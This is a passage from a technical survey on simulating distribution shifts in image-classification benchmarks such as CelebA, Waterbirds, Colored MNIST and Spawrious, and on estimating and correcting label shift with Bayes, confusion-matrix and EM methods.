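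The official test split has 180 images of blond men, so a balanced test set can have at most 720 images. Misclassifying a single image of a blond man lowers that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

### Other properties change as well

Resampling by one attribute also changes the frequency of every property associated with it. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the women in a dataset wear heavy make-up, that none of the men do, and that make-up is unrelated to hair colour among the women. In a training set of 450 blond women, 50 blond men, 50 non-blond women and 450 non-blond men, heavy make-up then appears in 54% of the blond images and 6% of the non-blond images. In a balanced test set, the figure is 30% for both.

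The experimenter chose only the association between hair and gender, but also created one between hair and make-up. If accuracy falls on the test set, the network may have relied on make-up, gender or both. We can't tell which from the fall alone, even though p(x|y,a) is the same in training and test. "Gender" here stands for everything in the photographs that differs between men and women.

Adding make-up to the table would separate the two if there were enough images. Capitani and colleagues wanted 100 test images per group but had to use fewer for heavy make-up, probably because few men in CelebA wear it. They chart how strongly each of their labels is associated with gender in every training and test set, which shows these side effects for the charted properties but not for properties that nobody annotated. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* acknowledges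 that an experimenter who samples older women and younger men can't ensure that skin tone, for example, is evenly distributed.

### A few counterexamples or none

An experimenter who simulates a spurious correlation also has to decide how many counterexamples to leave in the training set. Du and colleagues leave none, so their CelebA training photographs show only blond women and non-blond men. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* keeps 1%, following earlier research, and Capitani and colleagues keep 5%.

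Without counterexamples, "blond if the person is a woman" fits the training labels as well as a rule based on hair, so the average training loss doesn't favour either rule. Reweighting can't help because two of the groups are empty. What the network learns then depends on which property is easier to learn, any earlier training on other images, and information from outside the training photographs. Du and colleagues get such information from the balanced validation set, which they use to guide the weighting of each training image. They also add computer-generated images to the training data.

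With even a few counterexamples, the gender rule misclassifies some training images. A training method can give those images more weight.

The percentage alone doesn't show how many images the network has to learn from. In a training set of 227 images, 1% is about two images, whereas 5% of 4,480 is 224. Studies should therefore report the number of images as well as the percentage.

Whether to include counterexamples in the training set depends on what the experiment is meant to test. A training set without any tests which property a network relies on when both predict the labels equally well, and one with a few tests how well the network uses scarce evidence. A method that needs counterexamples can do well in the second test and fail completely in the first. The second test is closer to the usual situation, because large collections of photographs usually contain some exceptions, such as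 the blond men in CelebA.

### Photographs with context labels

In pictures of animals and objects, the attribute is often the setting. *MetaShift* (2022) reorganises existing photographs, such as those in the annotated collection Visual Genome, into 12,868 sets from 410 classes. Sets from the same class show it in different contexts, and a distance score measures how much any two sets differ. An experimenter can then train on some contexts and test on others, or mix them in chosen proportions.

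The most common task is telling cats from dogs, which exists in several versions. Yang and colleagues use location (indoors or outdoors) as the attribute, with cats more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors. Their 2,276 training images include all four combinations of animal and location. The smallest group has 196 images, so a balanced training set could have at most 784. Jiang and Teney also resampled indoor and outdoor cats and dogs. Their procedure gives 180 settings for each label-attribute pair, but they could build only 129 for this pair because some groups had too few images.

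Luo and colleagues use a different version of MetaShift. Their 1,024 training images include 348 of cats with beds, 202 of cats with sofas, 124 of dogs with benches and 350 of dogs with bikes. All 460 test images show cats or dogs with shelves. The two animals share no context in training, so there are no counterexamples, and the test context is an unseen attribute value. Neither is true of Yang and colleagues' version. Two accuracies reported "on MetaShift" may therefore come from quite different shifts.

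*NICO++* (2022) uses the same contexts for all its categories. The contexts are grouped into location (such as indoors or outdoors), background (such as water or grass) and time (such as winter or dim light). The images can therefore fill a table of every category by every context, although some combinations have few photographs.

Yang and colleagues take 60 classes and six contexts from NICO++ (autumn, dim, grass, outdoor, rock and water), which makes 360 groups. From each group they set aside 50 images for testing and 25 for validation, and train on the rest. Groups with fewer than 75 images don't appear in training. The training set has 62,657 images, with 811 in the largest group and none in some groups.

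They classify this as attribute generalisation, their term for attribute values missing from training. But a context missing for one class can still occur with others, so the network may already have seen plenty of water or grass. In that case only the combination is new, which is an easier problem than an entirely new context if the network can apply what it learned from other classes.

The missing combinations are also the ones with the fewest photographs, not a random selection. Some may be rare because the object seldom occurs in that setting or is hard to photograph there. Low accuracy on them could therefore reflect unusual or difficult pictures as well as their absence from training.

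## Simulating a shift by editing or generating images

Resampling can only select from existing photographs. If a dataset has too few pictures of some group, or none, researchers who want more have to make them. They edit real photographs, render scenes with a graphics program or generate pictures with a neural network. In each case, they set the attribute themselves instead of reading it from annotations.

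### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, which includes a pixel-level outline of every bird, and pasting them onto backgrounds from Places, a collection of scene photographs. Each background shows either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is the type of bird, and the attribute is the background. Seabirds such as gulls and waterfowl such as mallards count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds.

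In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The shares below are calculated from the counts in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*.

| Training images | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 (73.0%) | 184 (3.8%) | 3,682 (76.8%) |
| Waterbirds | 56 (1.2%) | 1,057 (22.0%) | 1,113 (23.2%) |
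| Total | 3,554 (74.1%) | 1,241 (25.9%) | 4,795 |

The odds ratio between background and class is 359, compared with 15.4 between blond hair and gender in CelebA. A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the training images correctly.

The validation and test sets, unlike the training set, have half of each type of bird on each background. At the training proportions, only one in twenty test waterbirds would be on land, too few to measure accuracy reliably. Sagawa and colleagues could avoid this problem because they chose the backgrounds, whereas nobody can add blond men to CelebA's test set in the same way. They balanced the validation set as well because, they warn, tuning each training method on a skewed one would be noisier.

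In this test set, the odds ratio falls from 359 to 1 and the share of water backgrounds rises from 26% to 50%. The four test groups differ in size because landbirds still outnumber waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network scored 97.3% when the group accuracies were weighted by each group's share of the training set, and 60.0% on the worst group.

Pasting removes an important side effect of resampling. If the experimenters choose at random which waterbirds go on land, the background is systematically related to the bird's species, pose and plumage only through the label. The cut-outs can still carry traces of the original photograph. For example, a swimming duck may be cut off at the waterline, which is a clue to the label on either background.

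Some of the labels are also wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* lists three landbirds labelled as waterbirds: the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark. All three names contain "tern", the name of a seabird on the list of waterbirds, so a text search for that word probably caused the error. Correcting the labels raised the worst-group accuracy of group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of training for the worst group, from 90.6% to 94.1%.

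Other versions change the strength of the correlation. For example, *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) also uses a version with a 100% correlation, which leaves no counterexamples in the training set.

### Colored MNIST

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses a simpler edit. MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Colored MNIST adds a colour to each one:

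1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the provisional label 0, and the digits 5 to 9 the provisional label 1.
2. Flip each provisional label with a probability of 25% to get the final label.
3. Pick the colour that matches the final label (green for 0, red for 1), then switch it with a probability of 20% in one training set, 10% in another and 90% in the test set.

The colour therefore matches the label in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set. Each label and each colour still makes up about half of the images in every set, so this is almost a pure correlation shift. The odds ratios are 16 and 81 in the two training sets and 1/81 in the test set.

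Because of the label noise in step 2, no rule based on the digit's shape can be right more than 75% of the time. If the two training sets are equally large, colour is right for 85% of their images. When the two clues disagree, the odds in favour of the colour are

(0.85 / 0.15) · (0.25 / 0.75) = 1.9

The best guess on such images is therefore always the label that the colour indicates, even for a learner that identifies every digit correctly. A standard network scored 87.4% on the training images and 17.1% on the test images. No rule can be expected to score above 85% on new images of the same kind as the training images, so the network had probably memorised some of the noisy labels as well. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test images.

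In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, apart from labelling mistakes, so a network could classify every training image correctly without using the background. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, a network that ignores the colour is about ten percentage points less accurate on data like the training set. To produce such a network, a training method therefore has to use something besides that accuracy, such as the difference between the two training sets.

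In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) made three parts of this recipe adjustable. Changing the share of images with label 1 gives a label shift, and changing how often the colour disagrees with the label gives a correlation shift. Changing the label noise alters the images inside each group. At 25% noise, 25% of the red images with label 1 show a digit from 0 to 4, and at 40% noise, 40% do. In their tests, a standard network was very sensitive to the colour setting. A network trained with group DRO was hardly affected by that setting, but its accuracy fell sharply when the label noise changed.

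### Rendered datasets

In a rendered dataset, a program generates each image from a list of properties. dSprites shows a square, an ellipse or a heart in 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 × 32 positions, which makes 737,280 images. Shapes3D shows one object in a simple room, with 10 colours each for the floor, the wall and the object, 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 viewing angles, which makes 480,000 images.

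dSprites and Shapes3D each contain every combination of their listed properties exactly once, so no two properties are associated until the experimenter selects images. With shape as the label and object colour as the attribute, Shapes3D has 40 groups of 12,000 images each. The experimenter can choose almost any mix of these groups without running out of images, and no unlisted property can change along with the attribute. The original dSprites shapes are all white, so experimenters who want to vary their colour have to add it.

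A coloured heart on a plain background is less realistic than a photograph because it has no clutter, changing light or ambiguous cases. Colour may also be much easier to recognise than shape in such images, and the relative difficulty of recognising the label and the attribute could be quite different in photographs of faces.

### Text-to-image benchmarks

Text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, produce more realistic images. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to create about 152,000 images of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. Their descriptions specified the breed and location and varied the fur colour, pose and time of day. The model sometimes left out the dog, so they ran a captioning network on every image and kept only those whose captions contained key words such as "dog".

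In the one-to-one version of the benchmark, each breed has its own background, which appears in 97% of its images in one training set and 87% in another. The remaining images of all four breeds share a single background, which gives no clue to the breed. A rule such as "desert means bulldog" is therefore never wrong in training. In the test set, every breed appears on a background it never had in training, usually one that was paired with another breed.

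In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds and the other two breeds share two different ones. In the hardest case, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow, and labradors and corgis appear in mountains and deserts. The test set swaps the backgrounds between the two pairs. A network that uses the background to pick the pair, and the dog's appearance to choose a breed within it, classifies every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly.

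Lynch and colleagues labeled versions easy or hard by how well a standard network performed on them, so a low score on a hard version is partly a result of how they selected it. They offer no theoretical explanation for the differences. They reported that no method exceeded 70% on the hardest version with ResNet-50, a common image network. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, found that standard training of the same type of network reached 77.4% on average and 54.9% on the worst group. Their own method, which discourages the classifier from using the parts of the image that reveal the background, reached 82.2% and 66.3%. Since standard training alone exceeded 70% on average, details such as the network's starting weights may matter as much as the method.

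The descriptions vary pose and fur colour separately from the background, but the model generates the dog and the scene together. If most dogs on beaches in its training data were wet, the dogs it generates on beaches may be wet too. Checking a caption for the word "dog" would not reveal this or confirm that the dog is the right breed.

Luo and colleagues use a similar model to improve a classifier rather than test it. They add generated images, mostly of rare kinds, to the training set.

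### A causal simulation of faces

Many properties of a face depend on each other, so a change in one often changes others. Zhang and colleagues simulated such changes for CelebA with CausalGAN, an image generator that Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues introduced in *CausalGAN* (2017). CausalGAN uses a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from gender to moustache means that gender affects whether someone has one. One network produces attribute values that follow the graph, and a second network, trained on CelebA photographs, generates a face from those values.

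The classifier's task is to recognise gender. Zhang and colleagues include nine CelebA properties and choose a probability for each one given its causes. For smiling, the causes are gender and age:

log-odds of smiling = 0.25 − 0.5 · male + 0.5 · young

Here "male" and "young" are 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a log-odds value s corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). About 68% of young women smile, as do 56% of young men, 56% of older women and 44% of older men.

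The simulation then works as follows:

1. Draw the person's age group and gender, each with even odds.
2. Draw the other properties in the order of the arrows, so that smiling comes before an open mouth and narrow eyes, which partly depend on it.
3. Generate a face with these nine values.
4. Train a gender classifier on the generated faces, without giving it the other eight values.
5. Change one or more of the probabilities, generate 10,000 new faces and measure the accuracy again.

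The log-odds of wearing lipstick are 3 − 5 · male, so 95% of women and 12% of men wear it. Changing the 3 makes lipstick more or less common but leaves its odds ratio with gender unchanged. Changing the −5 changes the odds ratio and therefore the strength of the correlation.

When Zhang and colleagues varied the probabilities of lipstick and an open mouth together, accuracy fell by up to 6 percentage points, mostly because of the change in lipstick. This is expected, because in the simulation lipstick is strongly correlated with gender (−0.84) and an open mouth is almost uncorrelated with it (−0.04).

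### What generation adds to resampling

Suppose an experimenter wants 90% of the simulated faces to smile. Selecting more smiling faces would raise the share of women from 50% to 54%, because women smile more often among these faces. Raising the probability that a face smiles instead keeps the share of women at 50%. Resampling separately within each combination of gender and age would also keep it at 50%, but the nine properties together have 512 combinations, many of which are rare or missing in real photographs.

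Kocaoglu and colleagues show how a generator can produce combinations of attributes that never occur in the training data, such as women with moustaches. Selecting faces with a moustache from their simulation gives only men. Setting the moustache to "yes" for everyone leaves the share of men at 42%, so most of the faces are women.

Generating new images can also test predictions about a shift. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* used an earlier version of the CelebA simulation, with 31 adjustable probabilities, to search for the small changes that lower accuracy most. A search that reweighted existing images predicted that accuracy would fall from 91.2% to 82.1%, but on newly generated images it was 88.9%. A search based on a mathematical approximation found more harmful changes, lowering the true accuracy to 87.4% on average. In one typical example, none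 of 400 random changes of the same size lowered accuracy as much.

### What generator errors add

The same generator produces the training and test images, so the distribution of images for each combination of the nine properties is the same in both. Errors in the generator therefore don't invalidate the comparison within the simulation, but they may mean that its result doesn't carry over well to photographs.

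If the generator blurs or distorts rare combinations of attributes, for instance, making them more common lowers accuracy even if the classifier would handle real photographs of such people well. Kocaoglu and colleagues found that image quality fell for rare properties when they removed one component of a related generator. Their proof that the method works assumes perfect training and a dataset in which every combination occurs, so it doesn't cover missing combinations such as women with moustaches.

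The causal graph can also be wrong. Kocaoglu and colleagues point out that a wrong graph can reproduce the original data but give the wrong result when someone changes a property. The chosen probabilities may be unrealistic too, as in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, where half of the men are bald.

Finally, the generator also learns associations between properties in the graph and properties outside it. If lipstick usually goes with eye make-up in CelebA, adding lipstick to a simulated face may also add eye make-up.

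### Changing the images within a group

All the simulations so far, except the one that changes the label noise, keep the kind of image in each group the same in training and test. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changes it for the rarest group. Besides the CelebA version, where the blond men wear glasses only at test, it includes versions of Waterbirds and Colored MNIST. In the Waterbirds version, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, in training and all seabirds, such as gulls and albatrosses, at test. In the Colored MNIST version, the red digits with label 1 are upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees at test.

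| Worst-group accuracy of group DRO | Original | Changed within the group |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| Waterbirds, with corrected labels | 94.1% | 91.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 73.1% | 65.9% |

The paper's proposed method, which also accounts for changes within groups, reached 72.1% on the changed CelebA data. This is much better than group DRO but still far below the 90.4% that the proposed method reached on the original data. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so these scores depend on a small number of images.

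The large fall on CelebA may be caused by a new spurious correlation rather than by unfamiliar images in general. The training set has no blond men with glasses, so every man with glasses in it is "not blond". A table of hair colour, gender and glasses would show this correlation. The Waterbirds version similarly removes seabirds on land but keeps seabirds on water. Both are therefore shifts to unseen combinations of familiar properties, whereas turning the digits changes the images themselves.

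### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Control over the table | Realism | Is the attribute independent of the rest of the image, for a given label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling photographs | limited by the rarest group | real photographs | no, associated properties change too |
| Pasting or colouring | almost complete | real objects in artificial combinations | yes, if the choice is random |
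| Rendering | almost complete | low | yes, if the selection is random |
| Text-to-image model | high, if the model follows the description | often close to photographs | uncertain, since the model draws everything together |
| CausalGAN | high for the properties in the graph | weaker for rare combinations | no, related properties can change too |

Changing one attribute independently of the others matters most when the aim is to find out what a classifier relies on. If two sets of images differ only in their backgrounds, any difference in accuracy must come from the background.

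This favours edited images, but only some attributes can be edited without changing the object that the classifier has to recognise. Backgrounds, colours and watermarks can be, because they are separate from that object. Delzer and Bender, for example, use a watermark in a smile-recognition task. Gender is visible in a photograph only through features such as the jaw, hair and make-up, so any edit that changes it also changes the face in other ways.

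## How label shift affects a classifier and how it is corrected

A label shift changes only how common each label is, so a fixed classifier keeps its accuracy on each label. Suppose images with some property, such as a smile, are labeled positive, and the classifier is right on 90% of positive images and 80% of negative ones. If half the images are positive, its overall accuracy is (90 + 80) / 2 = 85%. If 90% of them are positive, its overall accuracy rises to 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89%.

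Calling every image positive would score 90%, so the apparent improvement is misleading. The classifier's threshold for a positive answer suits the training proportions and is now too strict. Its probabilities are wrong for the same reason, and both problems can be corrected without retraining.

### Correcting the predicted probabilities

By Bayes' rule, the probability of label y for an image x is proportional to p(x|y) · p(y) in training and to p(x|y) · q(y) at test. The two expressions differ only by the factor q(y)/p(y). To get the test probability, multiply each predicted probability by the ratio of the new label frequency to the old one, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

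q(y|x) = p(y|x) · [q(y)/p(y)] / Σ p(y′|x) · [q(y′)/p(y′)], summed over all labels y′

For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives might give an image a 0.4 probability of being positive. If 90% of the test images are positive, multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its test frequency to its training frequency gives 0.4 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.72 for positive and 0.6 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.12 for negative. The corrected probability of being positive is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.12) = 0.857, so the prediction changes from negative to positive. The same change occurs for every image with an original probability between 0.1 and 0.5.

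The correction matters most for ambiguous images. It changes a confident prediction less, so an original probability of 0.01 rises only to 0.08. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) trained networks on three medical datasets with equal numbers of both labels, then tested them on data with the labels split 20:80. Correcting with the true proportions raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes and from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders. For breast cancer, where the network was already right in 91.3% of cases, accuracy rose only to 92.6%.

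### Estimating the new proportions without labels

The formula needs the test proportions q(y), and usually nobody has labelled the test images. Counting the classifier's answers isn't enough, because some of them are wrong. But if its error rates are known from labelled images kept out of training, they can be used to work backwards. With the rates above and an unknown share π of positives,

predicted-positive rate = 0.9 · π + 0.2 · (1 − π)

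If the classifier calls 62% of the test images positive, then π = (0.62 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 60%.

With more labels, the same reasoning gives one equation per label. The error rates form a table called a confusion matrix, and solving the equations means inverting it. Saerens and colleagues already described this as the standard procedure. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved that the estimates approach the true proportions as the numbers of labelled and test images grow, under three assumptions:

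- The distribution of images within each label, p(x|y), is the same in training and at test.
- Every label in the test data also occurs in the training data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible, which for two labels means that the classifier calls positives and negatives positive at different rates.

The method can use an inaccurate or biased classifier, but a poor one makes the estimate noisy. In the example, a sampling error of one percentage point in the predicted-positive rate shifts the estimate by 1/0.7 = 1.4 points. If the two rates were 55% and 45%, the same error would shift the estimate by 10 points. The estimate can also be negative, for instance if the classifier labels only 15% of the test images positive. Lipton and colleagues set negative values to zero.

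Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method, which uses the predicted probabilities instead of the yes/no answers. It is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimating quantities when part of the data is missing, here the test labels:

1. Start with the training proportions as a guess for the test proportions.
2. Correct the predicted probabilities of every test image with the formula above, using the current guess.
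3. Average the corrected probabilities over all test images and take the result as the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the classifier in the example was trained on balanced data and gives only two different outputs. Of the training images it calls positive, 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82% are actually positive, and of those it calls negative, 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 11% are actually positive. If it calls 62% of the test images positive, the estimate of π starts at 50%, rises to 55%, 57% and 59% in successive updates, and converges to 60%, the same answer as before.

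The two methods can give different estimates with real classifiers. On artificial data with 10% positives, Saerens and colleagues' networks gave an average estimate of 14.7% with EM and 18.1% with the confusion matrix. The accuracies after correction were closer, at 93.6% and 93.1%, compared with 90.1% without correction. Correcting when the class proportions had not changed lowered accuracy slightly, from 87.0% to 86.9% with EM. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend a statistical test for a change in proportions before correcting.

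### Newer estimators

EM depends on calibration. When a calibrated classifier gives images a probability of 0.8 for a label, about 80% of them have that label. Neural networks are often overconfident, so researchers usually use labelled validation images to adjust the networks' outputs before running EM.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) shows how much this matters. Its method, LEIP, first counts the labels of the most confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining images in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each prediction with the current proportions and adds the resulting label to the count. The method was tested on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with label proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1 for each label. The table gives the mean squared error, in thousandths,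 of the estimated ratios q(y)/p(y) with 2,500 validation images.

| Method | Uncalibrated | Calibrated, with a correction for each label |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix, regularised | 5.27 | 4.66 |
| EM | 14.06 | 3.16 |
| LEIP | 12.62 | 2.07 |

Better estimates did not improve the classifier much. At larger α, correcting the predictions hardly changed accuracy. At α = 0.1, it raised accuracy slightly but considerably lowered the average of the accuracies on the individual labels. This happened because the correction aims for the fewest errors overall, which makes the classifier more reluctant to choose labels that are rare in the test set. The test proportions are therefore unsuitable for the formula when all labels matter equally.

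Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, worked with 100 or more classes, some of them much rarer than others in the training data. Averages for rare classes are unreliable because they cover few images, so their version of step 3 adds an artificial count to each class and adjusts these counts every round. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, its estimated proportions were up to 40% closer to the true ones than those of earlier methods, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A version that updates the estimate after each new image, without storing earlier images, was up to 12% closer.

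### When the correlation changes too

All these estimators assume that p(x|y) stays fixed, and a change in the association between label and attribute breaks that assumption. Suppose the classifier in the example relies heavily on an attribute, such as an open mouth when the label is smiling. It classifies 98% of positives with the attribute as positive, and 18% of positives without it. It also classifies 92% of negatives with the attribute as positive, and 12% of negatives without it.

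In training, 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives had the attribute. The overall rates were then the familiar ones:

positives: 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 18 = 90%

negatives: 0.1 × 92 + 0.9 × 12 = 20%

At test, half the images of each label have the attribute, so the classifier calls (98 + 18) / 2 = 58% of positive images and (92 + 12) / 2 = 52% of negative images positive. If 80% of the test images are positive, it calls 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 52 = 56.8% of all test images positive. The confusion-matrix method still uses the training rates, so it estimates the share of positive test images as (0.568 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 53%.

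More test images wouldn't fix the estimate. With these rates, it lies between 46% and 54% whatever the true share of positives is, because the predicted-positive rate now depends mostly on how common the attribute is.

Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the label shift assumption fails when an unobserved variable affects both the image and the label. They suggest checking for this by weighting the training images by the estimated ratios and comparing their features with those of the test images. In the example, about 52% of the weighted training set would have open mouths, close to the 50% in the test set. The check would therefore miss the problem if it compared only that feature, but could reveal it by comparing how smiles and open mouths occur together.

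### Treating label and attribute as one label

Sun and colleagues repair the method by making the classifier predict the pair (y,a) instead of y alone. A change in the label-attribute table is then a label shift over the pairs, so EM can estimate the new table and the same formula corrects the probabilities:

q(y,a|x) ∝ p(y,a|x) · q(y,a) / p(y,a)

Adding up the results over the attribute values gives the probability of each label. The earlier paper *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* used a similar idea with unannotated subclasses.

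In the smiling example, 45% of the training faces smile with an open mouth, 45% don't smile and have a closed mouth, and each of the other two groups makes up 5%. For a photograph that clearly shows an open mouth, the classifier gives a 0.75 probability of a smile. If the four groups are equally common at test, multiplying each probability by the group's test share divided by its training share gives 0.75 × 25/45 = 0.42 for a smile and 0.25 × 25/5 = 1.25 for no smile. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give a corrected probability of 0.25 for a smile. Correcting for the label alone would leave the probability at 0.75, because half the faces smile in both sets.

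In principle, joint labels also solve the estimation problem above. Suppose the classifier recognises the attribute without error. Among test images with the attribute, it labels 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 92 = 96.8% as positive, and (96.8 − 92) / (98 − 92) gives the correct share of positives, 80%. But the divisor is now only 6 points, so a sampling error of one point shifts the estimate by about 17 points. This makes a classifier that has learned little besides the attribute hard to correct after training.

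Sun and colleagues therefore train the network to depend less on the attribute. During training, they use logit adjustment, which changes the network's scores so that it learns the probabilities that would be right if all groups were equally common. They then multiply these probabilities by each group's actual share of the training data, calibrate the result and run EM on the unlabelled test images.

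The method needs every test group to occur in training. It also needs attribute annotations, though a second network can fill in missing ones. With about 94% of the annotations missing, the classifier's worst-group accuracy before adaptation fell from 84.7% to 77.2% on CelebA but did not fall on Waterbirds.

### Adapting to the attribute or ignoring it

Many methods instead try to make the classifier ignore the attribute, so that accuracy doesn't suffer when the attribute's correlation with the label changes. Sun and colleagues argue that this discards useful information. The trade-off is easy to calculate on Colored MNIST, where the labels are noisy and the digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time. How often the colour gives the right label depends on the test set. The table shows the best accuracy each strategy can reach.

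| Colour agrees with label at test | Follow the colour, as learned in training | Ignore the colour | Adapt to the test table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | 90% |

When colour and label usually disagree in the test set, an adapted classifier treats each colour as evidence for the opposite label. Adapting has no advantage when colour and label are unrelated, and it would have none on any test set if shape always identified the label correctly.

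Sun and colleagues measured the same pattern on their own version of Colored MNIST and on chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, where the label was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was the patient's sex. They trained classifiers on data in which label and attribute were strongly correlated, then tested them on 21 mixtures, from complete agreement between the two to complete disagreement. The standard classifier got steadily worse as the test mixture moved away from the training mixture. Classifiers trained to ignore the attribute scored about the same on all the mixtures. The adapted classifier matched them when label and attribute were unrelated, and did better on the other mixtures.

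Results on benchmark photographs were less uniform. On Waterbirds, the adapted classifier averaged 95.2%, against 93.2% for standard training and 93.5% for training on equal-sized groups. On CelebA, whose test table is almost the same as its training table, it averaged 95.6%, slightly below the 95.9% of standard training.

Adaptation also caused a large loss in one group that the average does not show. On CelebA, it lowered accuracy on blond men from 84.7% to 51.3%, while raising accuracy on non-blond women from 91.4% to 97.6%. Blond men are so rare in the test set that adapting to its table makes the classifier less likely to answer "blond man" for any ambiguous photograph. Sun and colleagues therefore use the classifier without this step for worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, however, accuracy rose in all four groups. Changing the assumed table normally raises accuracy in some groups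 and lowers it in others, so something else, perhaps the calibration, probably contributed.

The dispute is therefore partly about the goal. Adapting makes sense for someone who wants the fewest errors on a known population and has a batch of unlabelled images from it. Sun and colleagues used batches of 64 or 512, and the larger batches gave results closer to those the true table would give. Ignoring the attribute is better if the images arrive one at a time from an unknown mixture, if rare groups matter as much as common ones, or if a rule forbids using an attribute such as sex.

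Both approaches also assume that the images within each group stay the same. Ignoring the attribute works best if some visible features depend on the label but not on the attribute. It fails if, for example, the only visible feature appears whenever either the label or the attribute is present. It also protects only against a change in the association between the label and the attribute. If the label proportions change as well, the classifier still needs the ordinary correction for label shift.

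Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, look for a way to use the attribute without annotations. They start from Stable Feature Boosting, a 2023 method that splits the image into stable content c, such as the animal, and changeable context b, such as the background. If the two are independent for a given label, their log-odds combine as

log-odds(y|c,b) = log-odds(y|c) + log-odds(y|b) − log-odds(y)

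Stable Feature Boosting relearns the middle term at test time, using the predictions from the content as provisional labels. It corrects the errors in these labels with the same calculation as the confusion-matrix method, separately for each context. This requires the probability of each label given the content to be the same in every environment, but label shift changes that probability. Li and colleagues therefore let the last term change too, and use the context to infer which of several training environments an image resembles. Their method needs data from several environments and further assumptions to guarantee that the network can separate content from context.

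### When the images change as well

Outside simulations, label proportions often change together with the images. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 13 domain adaptation methods, which use unlabelled test data to adjust a classifier, handle both changes at once. It started with 14 datasets of images, text and tables that already contain a change, such as from photographs to sketches, and added label shifts of different sizes by drawing label proportions from a Dirichlet distribution. This gave 560 pairs of training and test sets.

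Without an added label shift, the adaptation methods often beat a classifier trained only on the original data. Under the most severe label shift, almost all of them did worse than that classifier on images. Some of the methods try to give the network's features the same distribution on the training and test images. If they succeed, the network must predict the same share of each class in both sets, which causes errors when the true shares differ. For example, suppose 50% of the training images and 80% of the test images show cats. A network that is perfect on the training images then labels 50% of the test images as cats, so it misclassifies at least 30% of the test images.

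Garg and colleagues combined two known corrections. During training, they resampled the data to make all labels equally common, using predicted labels for the test images. After training, they estimated the test label proportions and applied the Bayes correction. These steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large label shifts and changed it by less than half a point when the label proportions stayed the same. The correction helped even though p(x|y) had changed, which violates the estimators' main assumption. Garg and colleagues had no theory for how large such a violation can be before the estimates fail.

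Tasche examines a more structured combination, in which a label shift and a covariate shift follow one another. The ratio of test to training probability is then a product of one factor for the image and one for the label. If the image reveals the attribute, this includes any mixture of label shift and attribute shift, but not a correlation shift, because no such product can change the odds ratio. Even in this restricted setting, unlabelled test images are not enough to identify the shift. If smiling faces become more common, for instance, the cause could be a label shift or a covariate shift that brings in more photographs of that kind. Joint adaptation avoids this ambiguity only by assuming that the images within each group have not changed.

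Some recent methods adjust the network on test images without estimating a table. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports gains in average accuracy of 4.54% on Colored MNIST and 1.37% on Waterbirds over the next-best method. The gains were 2.43% and 0.96% on two datasets where the image style changes, for example from photographs to cartoons or clip art.

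## How attribute shift and unseen attribute values affect a classifier

If an image shows the attribute, an attribute shift doesn't change the correct probability of each label for that image, so the classifier's predictions don't need the correction after training that label shift calls for. Accuracy can still fall for two reasons. The kinds of images the classifier gets wrong more often may become more common, which lowers overall accuracy even if accuracy within each group stays the same. The training set may also have had too few images with some attribute value for the classifier to learn them well.

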